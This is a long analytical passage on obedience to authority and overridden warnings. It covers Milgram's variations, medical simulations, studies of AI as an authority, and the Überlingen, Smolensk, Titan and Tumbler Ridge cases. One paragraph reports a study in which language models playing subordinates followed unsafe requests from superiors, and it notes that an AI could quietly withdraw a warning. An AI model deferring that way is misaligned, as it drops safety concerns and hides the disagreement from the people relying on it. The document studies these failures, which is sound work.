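At the strict setting, 8 of the 18 monthly warnings are true, so the odds that a given warning is true are 4 to 5, or a 44% chance. The careful head of engineering from the earlier example says to go ahead after 90% of false alarms but only 5% of true warnings. That person's approval therefore multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or 1/18, and the chance that the warning is true falls to about 4%. If a careless head says to go ahead after 90% of all warnings, whether true or false, the chance stays at 44%.

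Both heads type the same four words, so the engineer can't tell how much to rely on the approval without knowing what the head looked at.

### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962 covered a much wider range of circumstances. A volunteer, the "teacher", tested a "learner" in the next room on word pairs and gave what appeared to be an electric shock for each mistake, moving up one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If a teacher hesitated, an experimenter urged them to continue. Milgram (1963) reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* that 26 of 40 teachers went up to 450 volts.

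To get that far, participants had to pass switches labelled "Danger: Severe Shock", so the written warning on the equipment did not stop them. Most versions added a more vivid warning, the learner's protests. *The Perils of Obedience* describes the learner complaining loudly at 120 volts, demanding to leave at 150, screaming at 285 and going silent soon afterwards. These protests hardly changed how many people went that far.

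*The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter that reviews the studies, tabulates the results Milgram published in 1974. Several of the variations bear on warnings:

| Variation | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner protests from next door | 26 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 0 of 20 |
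| Experimenter says stop, learner asks to continue | 0 of 20 |
| A second experimenter takes the learner's place and protests | 13 of 20 |
| Someone else works the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

Each row is based on 20 or 40 people, and Milgram often changed more than one thing at a time. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) addressed both problems by pooling 21 conditions and estimating the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed to the end. The odds of full obedience fell to about a third of what they would otherwise be when the experimenter was absent, about an eighth when experimenters disagreed, and about a twelfth when fellow teachers refused. If 65% of a group would otherwise obey, those figures imply rates of roughly 37%, 20% and 13%.

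The estimate for disagreement is higher than the zero in the table because Haslam and colleagues counted a later part of the session, in which 4 of 20 teachers went to the end. Milgram's zero refers to the point at which the two experimenters disagreed. By either count, disagreement between authorities stopped most people.

For engineers whose managers approve things by chat, Hofling's study is probably a better guide than Milgram's telephone condition, in which fewer people obeyed. Hofling's doctor also gave his order by telephone, and nearly every nurse complied. The nurses were used to telephone orders, as engineers are used to approvals by chat, whereas Milgram's volunteers had met the experimenter in a laboratory and then lost sight of him. Distance also didn't always reduce obedience as much in Milgram's own experiments. In a similar condition with recorded instructions, which is missing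 from the 1974 results, 15 of 40 volunteers went to the end.

When two fellow teachers refused to continue, obedience collapsed, but when two pressed the volunteer to obey, 29 of 40 did so, barely more than usual. One plausible reason is that the experimenter was already pushing people to continue, so more pressure added little, while a refusal showed them that they could stop. In the shop, a second engineer who writes "I wouldn't run this" may therefore do more good than a larger warning.

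Whether the experimenter gave a direction at all had the largest effect in the pooled analysis. When teachers could choose the level, the average shock was below 60 volts, which was lower than the level at which the learner first grunted. Hardly anyone wanted to give strong shocks, and the people who gave them did so because someone told them to. A head of engineering who replies "It's your call" may get a very different result from one who replies "Go ahead", even if both think the job is harmless.

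At the other extreme, 37 of 40 participants continued when they only read out the questions and someone else worked the switches. Milgram thought this arrangement was more common in everyday life. An engineer who passes on the head's approval to an AI agent, which then deletes the database, is in a similar position.

### Why Milgram's volunteers went on

Milgram's explanation was that people under orders come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. One volunteer, whom he calls Fred Prozi, asked who would take responsibility if the learner was harmed. The experimenter said he would, and Prozi carried on to 450 volts. Dr Smith made the nurses a similar offer when he promised to sign the form. JoVE also cites a study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who refused wrong orders felt more personal responsibility than those who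 complied.

Some evidence counts against Milgram's account, though. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend it in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, but they report that when volunteers divided up the responsibility afterwards, the fully obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more of it than they gave themselves. They reply that people may have felt differently while they were pressing the switches.

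In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015; a different Haslam) offer a rival explanation called engaged followership, in which volunteers went on because they identified with the experimenter and the scientific work he represented. The main evidence comes from the experimenter's four scripted prompts, which ran from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice". Only the last was plainly an order, and people who heard it almost always refused. These were the most reluctant volunteers, since they had already resisted three prompts, but the order was still the least effective prompt in a later study that gave each one to different people.

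If that is right, a head of engineering who says "we need this done for the launch" will get more compliance than one who says "do it because I said so". The friendly request is also harder for an auditor to spot, because it involves no bullying.

Grzyb and Dolinski think the case for engaged followership is weak. They cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the cover story was a commercial marketing test instead of a memory study. They also cite an analysis of Milgram's conditions, in which full obedience averaged 54.61% where stopping meant confronting the experimenter and 11.25% where it didn't. This looks a lot like normative influence, because many people apparently wanted to stop but didn't want to defy someone to his face.

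Recordings of the sessions also challenge the idea that obedient volunteers were devoted helpers of science. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes Kaposi and Sumeghy's analysis of 136 tapes. Obedient volunteers broke the procedure of the memory test in 48.4% of shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Those who eventually quit broke it in 30.6% of sequences before they stopped. The obedient group kept giving shocks even as they undermined the test that was supposed to justify the shocks, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. The tapes can't show whether volunteers broke the procedure because of stress, because they forgot it or as a way of coping.

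### Doubts about whether people believed the danger

A more damaging criticism is that many volunteers may not have thought they were hurting anyone. Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 interviews recorded straight after the sessions. According to The Psychologist, most of the volunteers doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. Perry, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2019) that obedience rested on "commonsense judgements" about a scenario that convinced some people more than others.

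Some of this disbelief may have come afterwards. A person who has just pressed the 450-volt switch has a strong reason to say the shocks seemed harmless, especially to the experimenter who gave the orders. Still, Milgram's figures probably overstate how many people would knowingly injure a stranger on command.

Milgram's experiments may be less misleading about warnings. A person who overrides a warning usually thinks it will be all right, often because someone in charge seems calm. The experimenter told worried volunteers that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. If the volunteers believed him over the screams, they made the same mistake as an engineer who believes the head over the billing logs. The criticism makes the experiments look more like informational influence and less like fear or cruelty.

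Later researchers have found ways to avoid the problem. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a method in which participants give another person real shocks and know that they are real.

Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment kept the pretence but stopped at 150 volts. Of 40 people who tested the learner, 36 pressed all ten switches. Of another 40 who had first taught him the material, 31 did, a difference that could be due to chance. Obedience was still common in 2025, but the researchers had removed the learner's final demand to be let out and had told people at least three times that they could leave. The result is better evidence that people obey while the signs of danger are mild than that they override a strong warning.

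### Colleagues without any rank

People with no authority can also weaken a warning. In a thesis titled *Warning compliance*, McKenna (1988) gave people a chemistry task with a written instruction to put on a mask and gloves. Fewer complied when doing so took more effort. Whether the effort was large or small, people were more likely to put on the equipment if one other person did, and less likely if that person didn't.

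Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment (1968) is a more extreme case. Smoke came through a vent while participants filled in a questionnaire. Of the 24 who were alone, 18 reported it. When participants sat with two people working for the experimenters, who noticed the smoke and carried on writing, only 1 of 10 participants reported it. Most of those who didn't report the smoke had decided it was something harmless, such as steam.

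Nobody in that room told anyone to ignore the smoke. The same thing could happen in the shop's team chat if the engineer posts the database warning and a dozen colleagues read it without replying. Each may be waiting for someone who knows more, but to the engineer their silence looks like agreement that nothing is wrong.

### Junior clinicians and a senior's mistake

Medical simulations are closer to modern work than Milgram's laboratory was, and everyone in them has relevant training. Simply Psychology describes one by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), in which 48 teams resuscitated a simulated child. An actor playing a senior physician gave an incorrect order for a heart drug, and half of the teams followed it. *A taxonomy and rating system to measure situation awareness in resuscitation teams* describes a similar scene, in which the patient is a mannequin of a baby whose racing heart needs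 a controlled electric shock. A cardiologist walks in and orders a drug instead.

The figure of 24 out of 48 is probably the most useful single number here, because it comes from the recorded behavior of professional teams. It counts teams, so it doesn't show how many individuals would have refused if they had been alone. Teams followed the order more often when members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. Either factor could have caused the compliance, but the study didn't vary them experimentally.

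Speaking up is easier to measure than refusing. Violato and colleagues (2022) had 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students watch an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Thirty-eight of the students challenged the doctor directly. Students with more to think about challenged more often, which the researchers hadn't expected. Some actors came across as dismissive rather than authoritative, so the students didn't all face the same pressure. A challenge also doesn't protect the patient if the senior doctor carries on.

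*Facing hierarchy* reports trainees' reasoning in an obstetric simulation in which a supervising physician endorsed a wrong decision. One trainee reasoned that supervisors "have the clinical experience behind them", which is informational influence. Another explained not challenging the supervisor by saying "she's a staff" and "I'm in a training program", which sounds more like a response to rank. The supervisor was played by a more senior trainee whom they knew, but the role was still enough to produce deference.

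People are poor judges of how they would behave in these situations. Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. They were mostly students at a different hospital, so the comparison with the 22 nurses is rough. But psychiatrists made a similar mistake about Milgram's experiment, predicting that about one person in a thousand would give the strongest shock. In a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues, 414 adults read about Milgram's experiment and predicted far less obedience than he had found, and less for themselves than for others. Telling half of them the true figure made no significant difference to what they predicted for themselves. A company will therefore learn very little by asking its engineers whether they would stand up to the head of engineering.

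### Can a machine act as a second authority?

Milgram's volunteers stopped when a second experimenter told them to. If an AI's warning could play that part, it would be a powerful safeguard.

The other rows of the table suggest that this depends on the role of the person giving the warning. Most people went on when the learner said stop and the experimenter said go on, but everyone stopped when the experimenter said stop and the learner asked to continue. When a second experimenter took the learner's place and protested from there, 13 of 20 people shocked him to the end. This was the same 65% as for an ordinary learner, so his scientific standing did not protect him.

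A pop-up that anyone can dismiss is like Milgram's learner, whose objections could be ignored. An AI might be more like the second experimenter if the company announced that the AI's objections count, and that any job it puts on hold stays on hold until someone resolves the disagreement. The analogy is limited because Milgram's experimenters were people of equal status sitting at the same desk. His volunteers were also distressed and probably glad of a reason to stop, while an engineer with a deadline is more likely to want a reason to continue.

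Recent experiments suggest that people will take instructions from an AI. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins worth ten cents each, which vanished at one per second. People could stop the loss at any time, but the rule was to wait for a signal that came after 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule or benefited from it. When people believed that ChatGPT had set it, 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% when they believed that another participant had.

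This is good evidence that attributing a rule to an AI doesn't make people ignore it. But many people follow a rule simply because it is a rule, so the result doesn't show that the AI has much authority of its own. In addition, the human rule-setter was a stranger with no rank, and nobody told participants to break the rule.

The same seems to hold for advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reanalyses an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people received identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

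In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the two labels changed people's beliefs by similar amounts. However, any layperson could do the tasks, and the adviser had no power over anyone.

Seniority also affects how people respond to the AI itself. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from their own, professors accepted it 65.8% of the time, senior trainees 84.0% and junior trainees 79.7%. Professors who rejected the AI's answer were right in only 11 of 26 cases. The sample is small and the AI was very accurate on these images, but the result is a reason to be cautious about giving the right to override to the most senior person available, who may be the least willing to accept the AI's answer and not much more likely to be right.

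People probably won't heed the AI's warnings more if it seems more like a person. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* reports experiments in which humanlike AI agents influenced people less than robotic ones did. In a self-driving car simulation, people didn't consistently obey either kind.

The AI may also defer to rank. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which language models played bosses and subordinates. The models in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests from superiors. If the head of engineering can argue with the AI that issued the database warning, the AI may withdraw it, and the engineer would never learn of the disagreement.

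None of these experiments gives one person both an AI's warning and a superior's instruction to ignore it. Similar conflicts happen outside the laboratory, as in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, where one crew followed a controller against an automated alert. A direct test would show people the same flagged command and vary whether an AI or a colleague had flagged it, and whether a superior, a peer or nobody had said to go ahead. It would need false warnings as well as true ones, since people should follow a superior who overrules a false alarm.

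Without such a test, we can't tell whether people would heed an AI's warning more or less than a colleague's, or how often engineers in particular would give way. The obedience studies do give good reason to expect that people will disregard many correct warnings when a superior tells them to, and that they will do so less often if a colleague objects.

### A working figure for the shop

A designer who still has to choose a number could start with the half of Delaloye's teams that followed the wrong order, then try the extremes of 11% (Rank and Jacobson) and 95% (Hofling). At the strict setting, the shop's detector flags 8 dangerous commands a month, and staff who heed 60% of warnings stop 4.8 of them. If a senior person wrongly says "go ahead" to half of those 4.8, and staff follow that advice half the time, they stop 3.6. They stop 4.5 if they follow it 11% of the time, and 2.5 if they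 follow it 95% of the time.

The range is wide, but the shop can do more about another input, which is how often the senior person wrongly approves those commands. If that happens with only one in ten, staff still stop 4.3 a month even if they defer as readily as Hofling's nurses. Getting the head of engineering to open the warning before answering could therefore protect the database about as well as making every engineer less deferential.

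## Four cases of automated warnings that were not acted on

Some real accidents come closer than the experiments to a direct conflict between an automated warning and a superior's word. The four cases below come from aviation, deep-sea tourism and AI, and the same questions apply to each. What did the system detect and display? Who had the standing to overrule the warning, and what did the others involved know? Did people go ahead because they had stopped heeding warnings, or because they trusted or feared someone? What else could explain the outcome?

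The common account of a boss who ignored an alarm describes most of these cases poorly. Überlingen is the only one in which people heard a machine and a person give opposite instructions.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo jet with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Lake Constance. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system in which the computers on two aircraft exchange signals and coordinate an escape, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study from the US aviation regulator, sets out the last minute:

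| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 38 | The Tupolev's pilot in command announces "Descend!" |
| 36 | TCAS calls "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the DHL jet, whose crew obey. The Tupolev's copilot objects, "It says 'climb'", and hears the reply "He is guiding us down" |
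| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS calls for a faster descent in the DHL jet |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev that the traffic is at its two o'clock |
| 13 | The DHL crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller is busy on another channel |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb in the Tupolev |
| 5 | The copilot says again, "It says 'climb'" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board |

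The copilot was right but had the least standing of anyone in the discussion. The Tupolev carried an extra pilot that night because an instructor was training the commander to land at Barcelona. The copilot sat behind them with no assigned duties. The paperwork was inconsistent about which of the two in front was in charge, though the German investigators concluded that it was the instructor.

Rank may have made it harder for the copilot to press the point, but the reply, "He is guiding us down", sounds more like trust than fear. The speaker believed that someone on the ground could see the situation and was dealing with it. The controller's message also fitted what the crew knew, since they had been watching another aircraft at their own height for almost two minutes. The controller spoke first, and the pilot in command had already announced the descent by the time TCAS called "climb", so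 heeding the warning meant reversing a decision as well as contradicting a controller.

The crew didn't know that the controller had noticed the conflict late and was unaware of what TCAS was telling either crew to do. The controller also said the traffic was on the Tupolev's right, when it was approaching from the left. In the online shop example, the equivalent is a head of engineering who typed "go ahead" without having seen the warning. The copilot could only repeat what was on the display. A more useful objection would have been "the other aircraft is going down too". Anyone who knew that TCAS gives the two crews opposite instructions could have worked this out from the word "climb".

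The copilot also had little support from the Tupolev's operations manual, which described carrying out controllers' instructions as "the most important tool" and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, though elsewhere it emphasised following TCAS even against a controller. The DHL crew's manual, which drew on American guidance, clearly required them to follow TCAS. Investigators concluded that both crews had acted according to their training. Either rule might have worked if everyone had followed it, but the crews followed different rules and both aircraft descended. International rules now give TCAS priority.

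Conditions in Zurich explain much of what happened. One controller was resting, as was normal on quiet nights, and an unexpected arrival at a nearby airport had the other moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that should have shown the conflict, and the telephones were also down. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, the second person to have a correct warning, saw the danger on a working alert and tried three times to phone Zurich. That controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency but held back because the regulations required controllers to coordinate first with whoever was responsible for the airspace.

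The weight an investigator gives these conditions depends partly on when the timeline begins. If it begins in the cockpit, the crew's choice between the controller and the automated warning looks like the full explanation. The German report's timeline begins less than 14 minutes before the collision. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, began his at the start of the controllers' shift, then decided that even this was too late because the planning of the maintenance work also mattered. He noted that the German investigators had recommended backup telephones and better notice of maintenance but had not listed either problem among the causes.

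### Smolensk, 2010

On 10 April 2010, a Polish air force Tupolev was taking President Lech Kaczyński and a large delegation to Smolensk, in Russia, to commemorate the Katyn massacre. The minimum visibility for landing was 1,000 metres, but fog had cut it to 400, and the crew later heard that it was down to 200. They decided to make a trial approach, and the controller told them not to go below 100 metres. The plane descended below that height and struck trees short of the runway. All 96 people on board died.

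The aircraft had a terrain-warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground is too close. According to the Polish Committee for Investigation of National Aviation Accidents' *Final Report*, "terrain ahead" first sounded 12 seconds after the aircraft passed the outer radio beacon. A moment later the commander changed the pressure setting on his altimeter. This made the warning system overestimate the aircraft's height, and the warnings stopped. They began again 3 kilometres from the runway and continued until the aircraft rolled over. Based on the aircraft's speed, the order to abandon the approach came about 15 seconds after the warnings resumed.

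Two official investigations reached different conclusions about why the crew carried on. *Clash of Motives* (Lacagnina, 2011) summarises the report of the Interstate Aviation Committee, which led the Russian investigation. Lacagnina's later article, *Another Look at Smolensk* (2011), compares that report with the Polish committee's.

| | Russian-led investigation | Polish investigation |
|---|---|---|
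| Immediate cause | The crew failed to go to another airport | The crew descended too low and too fast without seeing the ground, and pulled up late |
| Air force commander-in-chief in the cockpit | His presence put "psychological pressure" on the pilot | His presence was unacceptable and may have distracted the crew |
| Altimeter | The navigator set it wrongly | A crew member changed it after the first terrain warning |
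| Call to abandon the approach | The copilot made it and the pilot did not respond | The pilot made it and the copilot acknowledged it |

The best evidence for pressure is an incident in August 2008, when another commander refused on safety grounds to land the president in Tbilisi, Georgia, despite direct orders from the president and the air force's deputy commander-in-chief. The Russian-led investigators found that "strict measures" against him followed. The Smolensk pilot had been the copilot on that flight, and the Smolensk copilot had been its navigator, so both had seen what happened to a commander who refused to land. That experience could have influenced them at Smolensk without anyone giving an order. According to the Polish investigators, the commander-in-chief spoke only twice, once to call out the height and once to remark on the lack of visibility.

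However, the pilot doesn't seem to have been afraid to disappoint his passengers. Well before the final approach, he told the president's protocol director that they couldn't land in these conditions. He said they would make one attempt, "probably for no good", and named two other airports. The protocol director came back and said the president had not yet decided what to do next. It was strange to leave that decision to a passenger, and this supports the idea that the crew didn't feel entirely free to decide, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted them to land at all costs.

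Both investigations place the call to abandon the approach at almost the same second of the cockpit recording, but they disagree about whose voice it is. The answer changes what the case shows about authority. If the copilot made the call and the pilot ignored it, this is a clear case of a junior officer objecting without effect. If the pilot made it himself, he was willing to give up the landing even with the head of the air force standing in the cockpit, but he decided too late.

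Lacagnina reports the Polish finding that a crew member changed an altimeter setting to "fool the TAWS", the terrain-warning system. His article names the copilot, but the Polish report names the commander. If the motive was to fool the system, that person treated the first warning as a nuisance, much as Claude Code users do when they write a rule that approves every command. This also fits distrust of the warning better than fear of a general. The new setting made the next mistake easier, because the commander's altimeter then read about 160 metres too high.

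The controller also repeatedly told the crew that they were "on track" and on the glide path, the correct slope down to the runway. When he first said so, they were 130 metres above it. When he reckoned they were 2 kilometres from the runway, they were 20 metres below the glide path and 80 metres to the left. The Polish investigators blamed a fault in the radar or its tuning. A crew who trusted those calls had some reason to doubt the terrain warnings, though the Russian-led investigators pointed out that the crew had plenty of other evidence that they were too low.

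Each country's investigators put more weight on the other side's failings, although the Polish committee also called its own air regiment's preparation for the flight hasty and haphazard. On this evidence, pressure is a good explanation for why the crew tried the approach, but a weaker one for why they didn't respond to the "pull up" warning. A pilot searching the fog for a runway, with a false altimeter reading and a controller assuring him that he was on course, could have missed or disbelieved that warning even if nobody important had been on board.

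### Titan, 2022 to 2023

OceanGate, an American company, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called Titan. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, a design with no recognised safety standard. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed during a dive, killing all five people inside, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive and the pilot. Nearly a year earlier, sensors on the hull had recorded signs of serious damage.

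Eight acoustic sensors monitored Titan's hull for cracking, and strain gauges measured how the hull changed shape under pressure. The pilot's display counted "hits", bursts of sound above a set level. It turned yellow at 30 hits in a dive and red at 50. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush chose these thresholds himself, and none of the employees whom investigators interviewed could explain how he had chosen them. The engineers had also wanted an audible alarm, but Rush was "totally against" one. No Titan dive ended early because of a warning from the system.

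On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from its 80th dive, the people inside and the crew of a small boat on the surface heard a loud bang. Five of the acoustic sensors recorded it, and some of the strain readings jumped at the same moment. The other three acoustic sensors had almost certainly stopped working, though the engineering director at the time later said he hadn't known this. Rush looked at the data and told the director, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The company attributed the bang to the hull shifting in its metal frame. Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the *Titanic*.

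The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concludes that the bang was probably the layers of the hull separating. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which made dives difficult to compare. When the board's investigators plotted the same figures against depth, a standard way to study how materials behave, they saw a clear change after dive 80. Until then, strain had risen in a straight line with depth, but on the next three dives the plots for some gauges curved near the surface. The board concluded that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately.

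By this report's definitions, OceanGate's automated system missed the danger, and it isn't clear that anyone overrode an automated warning. The safety board found that the sensors never produced a signal that would have triggered an alert. One reason is that OceanGate had based its warning levels on earlier hulls, which it had built by a different method and which made different sounds as they failed. The display also counted bursts, so even an enormous crack could add as little as one to the count, which reset to zero after every dive.

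However, the Coast Guard reports that the log for dive 83 lists 40 acoustic incidents per sensor, which was enough to turn the display yellow if an "incident" in the log was the same as a "hit" on the display. It is also unclear what the crew should have done about a yellow display. Employees told the Coast Guard that yellow meant ending the dive, but investigators found no written rule, and elsewhere the Coast Guard describes yellow as permission to continue with caution.

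People did warn Rush, and he set the warning aside. Several people had heard the bang. The engineering director noticed that some strain readings had shifted and told Rush. A contractor testified that when she took her concerns to the director of administration, she was told she had a "bad attitude" and lacked an "explorer mindset". She flew home the next day. The director of administration disputes her account of the conversation. After the 2022 season, the engineering director wanted to ship Titan back to the company's base and remove its lining to look for cracks. He was told this would cost too much, and he later left.

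People at OceanGate had reason to think objecting was risky. In January 2018 the director of marine operations reported visible flaws in material from the first hull, and Rush dismissed him within days. In 2019 the first director of engineering refused to approve a *Titanic* expedition after staff found a crack in that hull, and he also lost his job. In effect, Rush designed the warning, received it and was the only person who could set it aside. The company's safety manual gave a mission director the power to cancel a dive, but the Coast Guard describes several occasions when Rush, who was often the pilot, overruled or resisted the mission director.

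The two investigations differ on the role of OceanGate's culture. The safety board heard conflicting accounts of it: the operations manager said that safety was something Rush "preached a lot", while others described a company that ignored problems with the design. The board's statement of probable cause focuses on poor engineering, the flawed analysis of the data and weak regulation, and does not mention the culture. The Coast Guard's report lists a toxic workplace among the primary causes, but the Coast Guard's press release, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), lists the culture under "other factors".

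The distinction matters for designing safeguards because fixing either failure alone might not have saved Titan. If everyone at OceanGate had spoken freely, the staff would still have had the wrong graph, and the Coast Guard found that nobody on board the support ship with authority over the submersible's safety had the expertise to interpret the strain readings. Even the inspection that the engineering director wanted might not have revealed a split between layers in the middle of the hull wall. If the company had drawn the right graph but kept Rush as chief executive, an engineer would have had much stronger evidence, but Rush could still have said "let's dive again".

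The experience with the first hull suggests that outside testing after dive 80 might have worked. Staff heard cracking during several dives in 2019, but Rush wanted to go on. The *Titanic* dives stopped because people saw a crack and an outside laboratory then confirmed the damage. Outside testing after dive 80 would have given the decision to people who didn't depend on Rush for their jobs.

### Tumbler Ridge, 2025 to 2026

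In the most recent case, which involves an AI company, the automated system worked as intended. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about violence. Staff reviewed the conversations, and according to press reports some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

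OpenAI said that it referred users to the police when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that this account had not met that threshold. It said it kept the threshold high because people tell a chatbot private things, and reporting them too readily would invade their privacy and might send police to the homes of people who were never going to hurt anyone. The company later changed its criteria and said it would now refer such an account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

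Lawsuits over the shooting allege that OpenAI knew enough to see the danger and that its leaders overruled staff who wanted to report it. OpenAI denies the allegations.

People at the company seem to have understood this warning but disagreed about how the company should respond. Alert fatigue is a poor explanation for why the warning wasn't acted on, because people read the flag and argued about it. Fear of speaking up doesn't fit well either, if press reports are right that staff did speak up. The leaders probably knew no more about the user than the reviewers did, but they had the right to decide how much evidence justified calling the police.

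This case is also only a partial override, because OpenAI acted on the flag by closing the account, which protected its service from misuse. A ban does much less to protect anyone the user might attack, and the company can no longer see what that person would write there. A log entry of "action taken" would be accurate but would omit the more important decision, which was whether to do more to protect other people.

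The threshold depended on both how likely an attack was ("credible") and how soon it might come ("imminent"). The shooting happened about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who was convinced that the user was dangerous could still have concluded, correctly, that the case didn't meet the threshold. An imminence rule makes sense for deciding whether to call an emergency number, but it makes less sense for deciding whether to tell anyone outside the company at all, since the police can check things that a chatbot company can't, such as whether the person has access to guns.

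A lower threshold means more needless police visits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers see 2,000 accounts like this in a year and one belongs to a future killer. If they can narrow these down to the 50 most worrying without losing that one, the police make 49 needless visits for a chance to prevent a massacre. Many people would accept that. If the reviewers can't tell the accounts apart, the police make 1,999 needless visits, some of them to frightened teenagers who were writing fiction or venting. Whether OpenAI's old threshold was reasonable depends on how well reviewers can tell such accounts apart, which we can't learn from the shooting alone.

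### What accident files leave out

These cases show how a correct warning can fail, but they are well known because people died, so they can't be used to estimate how often overriding a warning is a mistake.

The two heads of engineering from the start of this account show why. The careless head destroyed needed data in 18 of 90 overrides, and the careful head in one of 73. Each head also correctly released 72 harmless jobs, but those jobs don't have files. Someone who reads only the files on lost databases will therefore find a wrong override in every file, whichever head was in charge.

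The real cases have the same gap. To learn whether pilots should trust a controller over TCAS, an investigator would need to know about every occasion when the two conflicted, including those that ended safely. Some of that evidence existed before the Überlingen collision. Johnson found that Swiss air traffic organisations had missed the chance to learn from two earlier near misses that were similar in some ways to the events before the collision. Near misses are valuable because they show the same behaviour in cases that were not selected for their bad outcomes, but people have to report them, and an organisation has to read the reports even when nobody has been hurt.

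Warnings that people heed leave even less evidence. The commander who refused to land at Tbilisi may have saved everyone on board, or he may have diverted a flight that would have landed safely. Nobody can know, and the only recorded consequence was his punishment. Before the Polish crew reached Smolensk, a Russian cargo aircraft had tried twice to land in the fog and then diverted to Moscow. Its crew also chose to attempt a landing and came to no harm, which is some reason to think the Polish crew's fatal mistake was descending below 100 metres, not deciding to try. Correct overrides are just as likely to go unrecorded. People remember Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, because the stakes were so high, but nobody writes a report when an engineer rightly ignores a mistaken flag during routine work.

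Knowing the outcome also changes how the evidence looks. The Coast Guard describes the damage to Titan as "immediately evident" once someone plots strain against depth, but its investigators knew that the hull had failed and which dive to examine. OceanGate's staff had to interpret a bang and several graphs, and they had a harmless explanation that might have been true. If Titan had been retired safely at the end of 2022, people might now see "let's dive again" as a sign that the founder kept his nerve.

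A fairer test is whether a criticism would still stand if everyone had survived. The criticism of Titan would, because plotting strain against depth was already standard practice, and carrying passengers after an unexplained bang, with three of eight acoustic sensors dead, was reckless. Criticism of the descent at Smolensk would also stand, because the crew had a clear limit of 100 metres and couldn't see the ground. The case against the Tupolev crew at Überlingen is weaker, because they followed their manual and a controller who appeared to have the traffic in view. The stronger criticism there is of the people who wrote the manuals and those who left one controller alone with broken equipment.

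OpenAI's decision is the hardest to judge this way. The company apologized and changed its criteria after the shooting, when everyone knew which account had mattered. To judge the old threshold fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts its staff had reviewed, how many they had reported to the police, and how many of the people behind the unreported accounts went on to hurt someone.

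## Guarding against obedience to a wrong warning

The warnings at Überlingen and Smolensk were correct, and many people might have lived if the crews had obeyed them. But obeying a wrong warning can be just as dangerous, which is why designers let people override warnings. One well-known override concerned a false report of nuclear attack.

### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a siren sounded. Within minutes the computers had reported five American missiles and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, his instructions were to report any launch to the country's leaders, and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. Instead, he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

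He was right that the warning was false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the sun, the satellite and an American missile field had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into sensors built to detect the heat of rocket exhaust.

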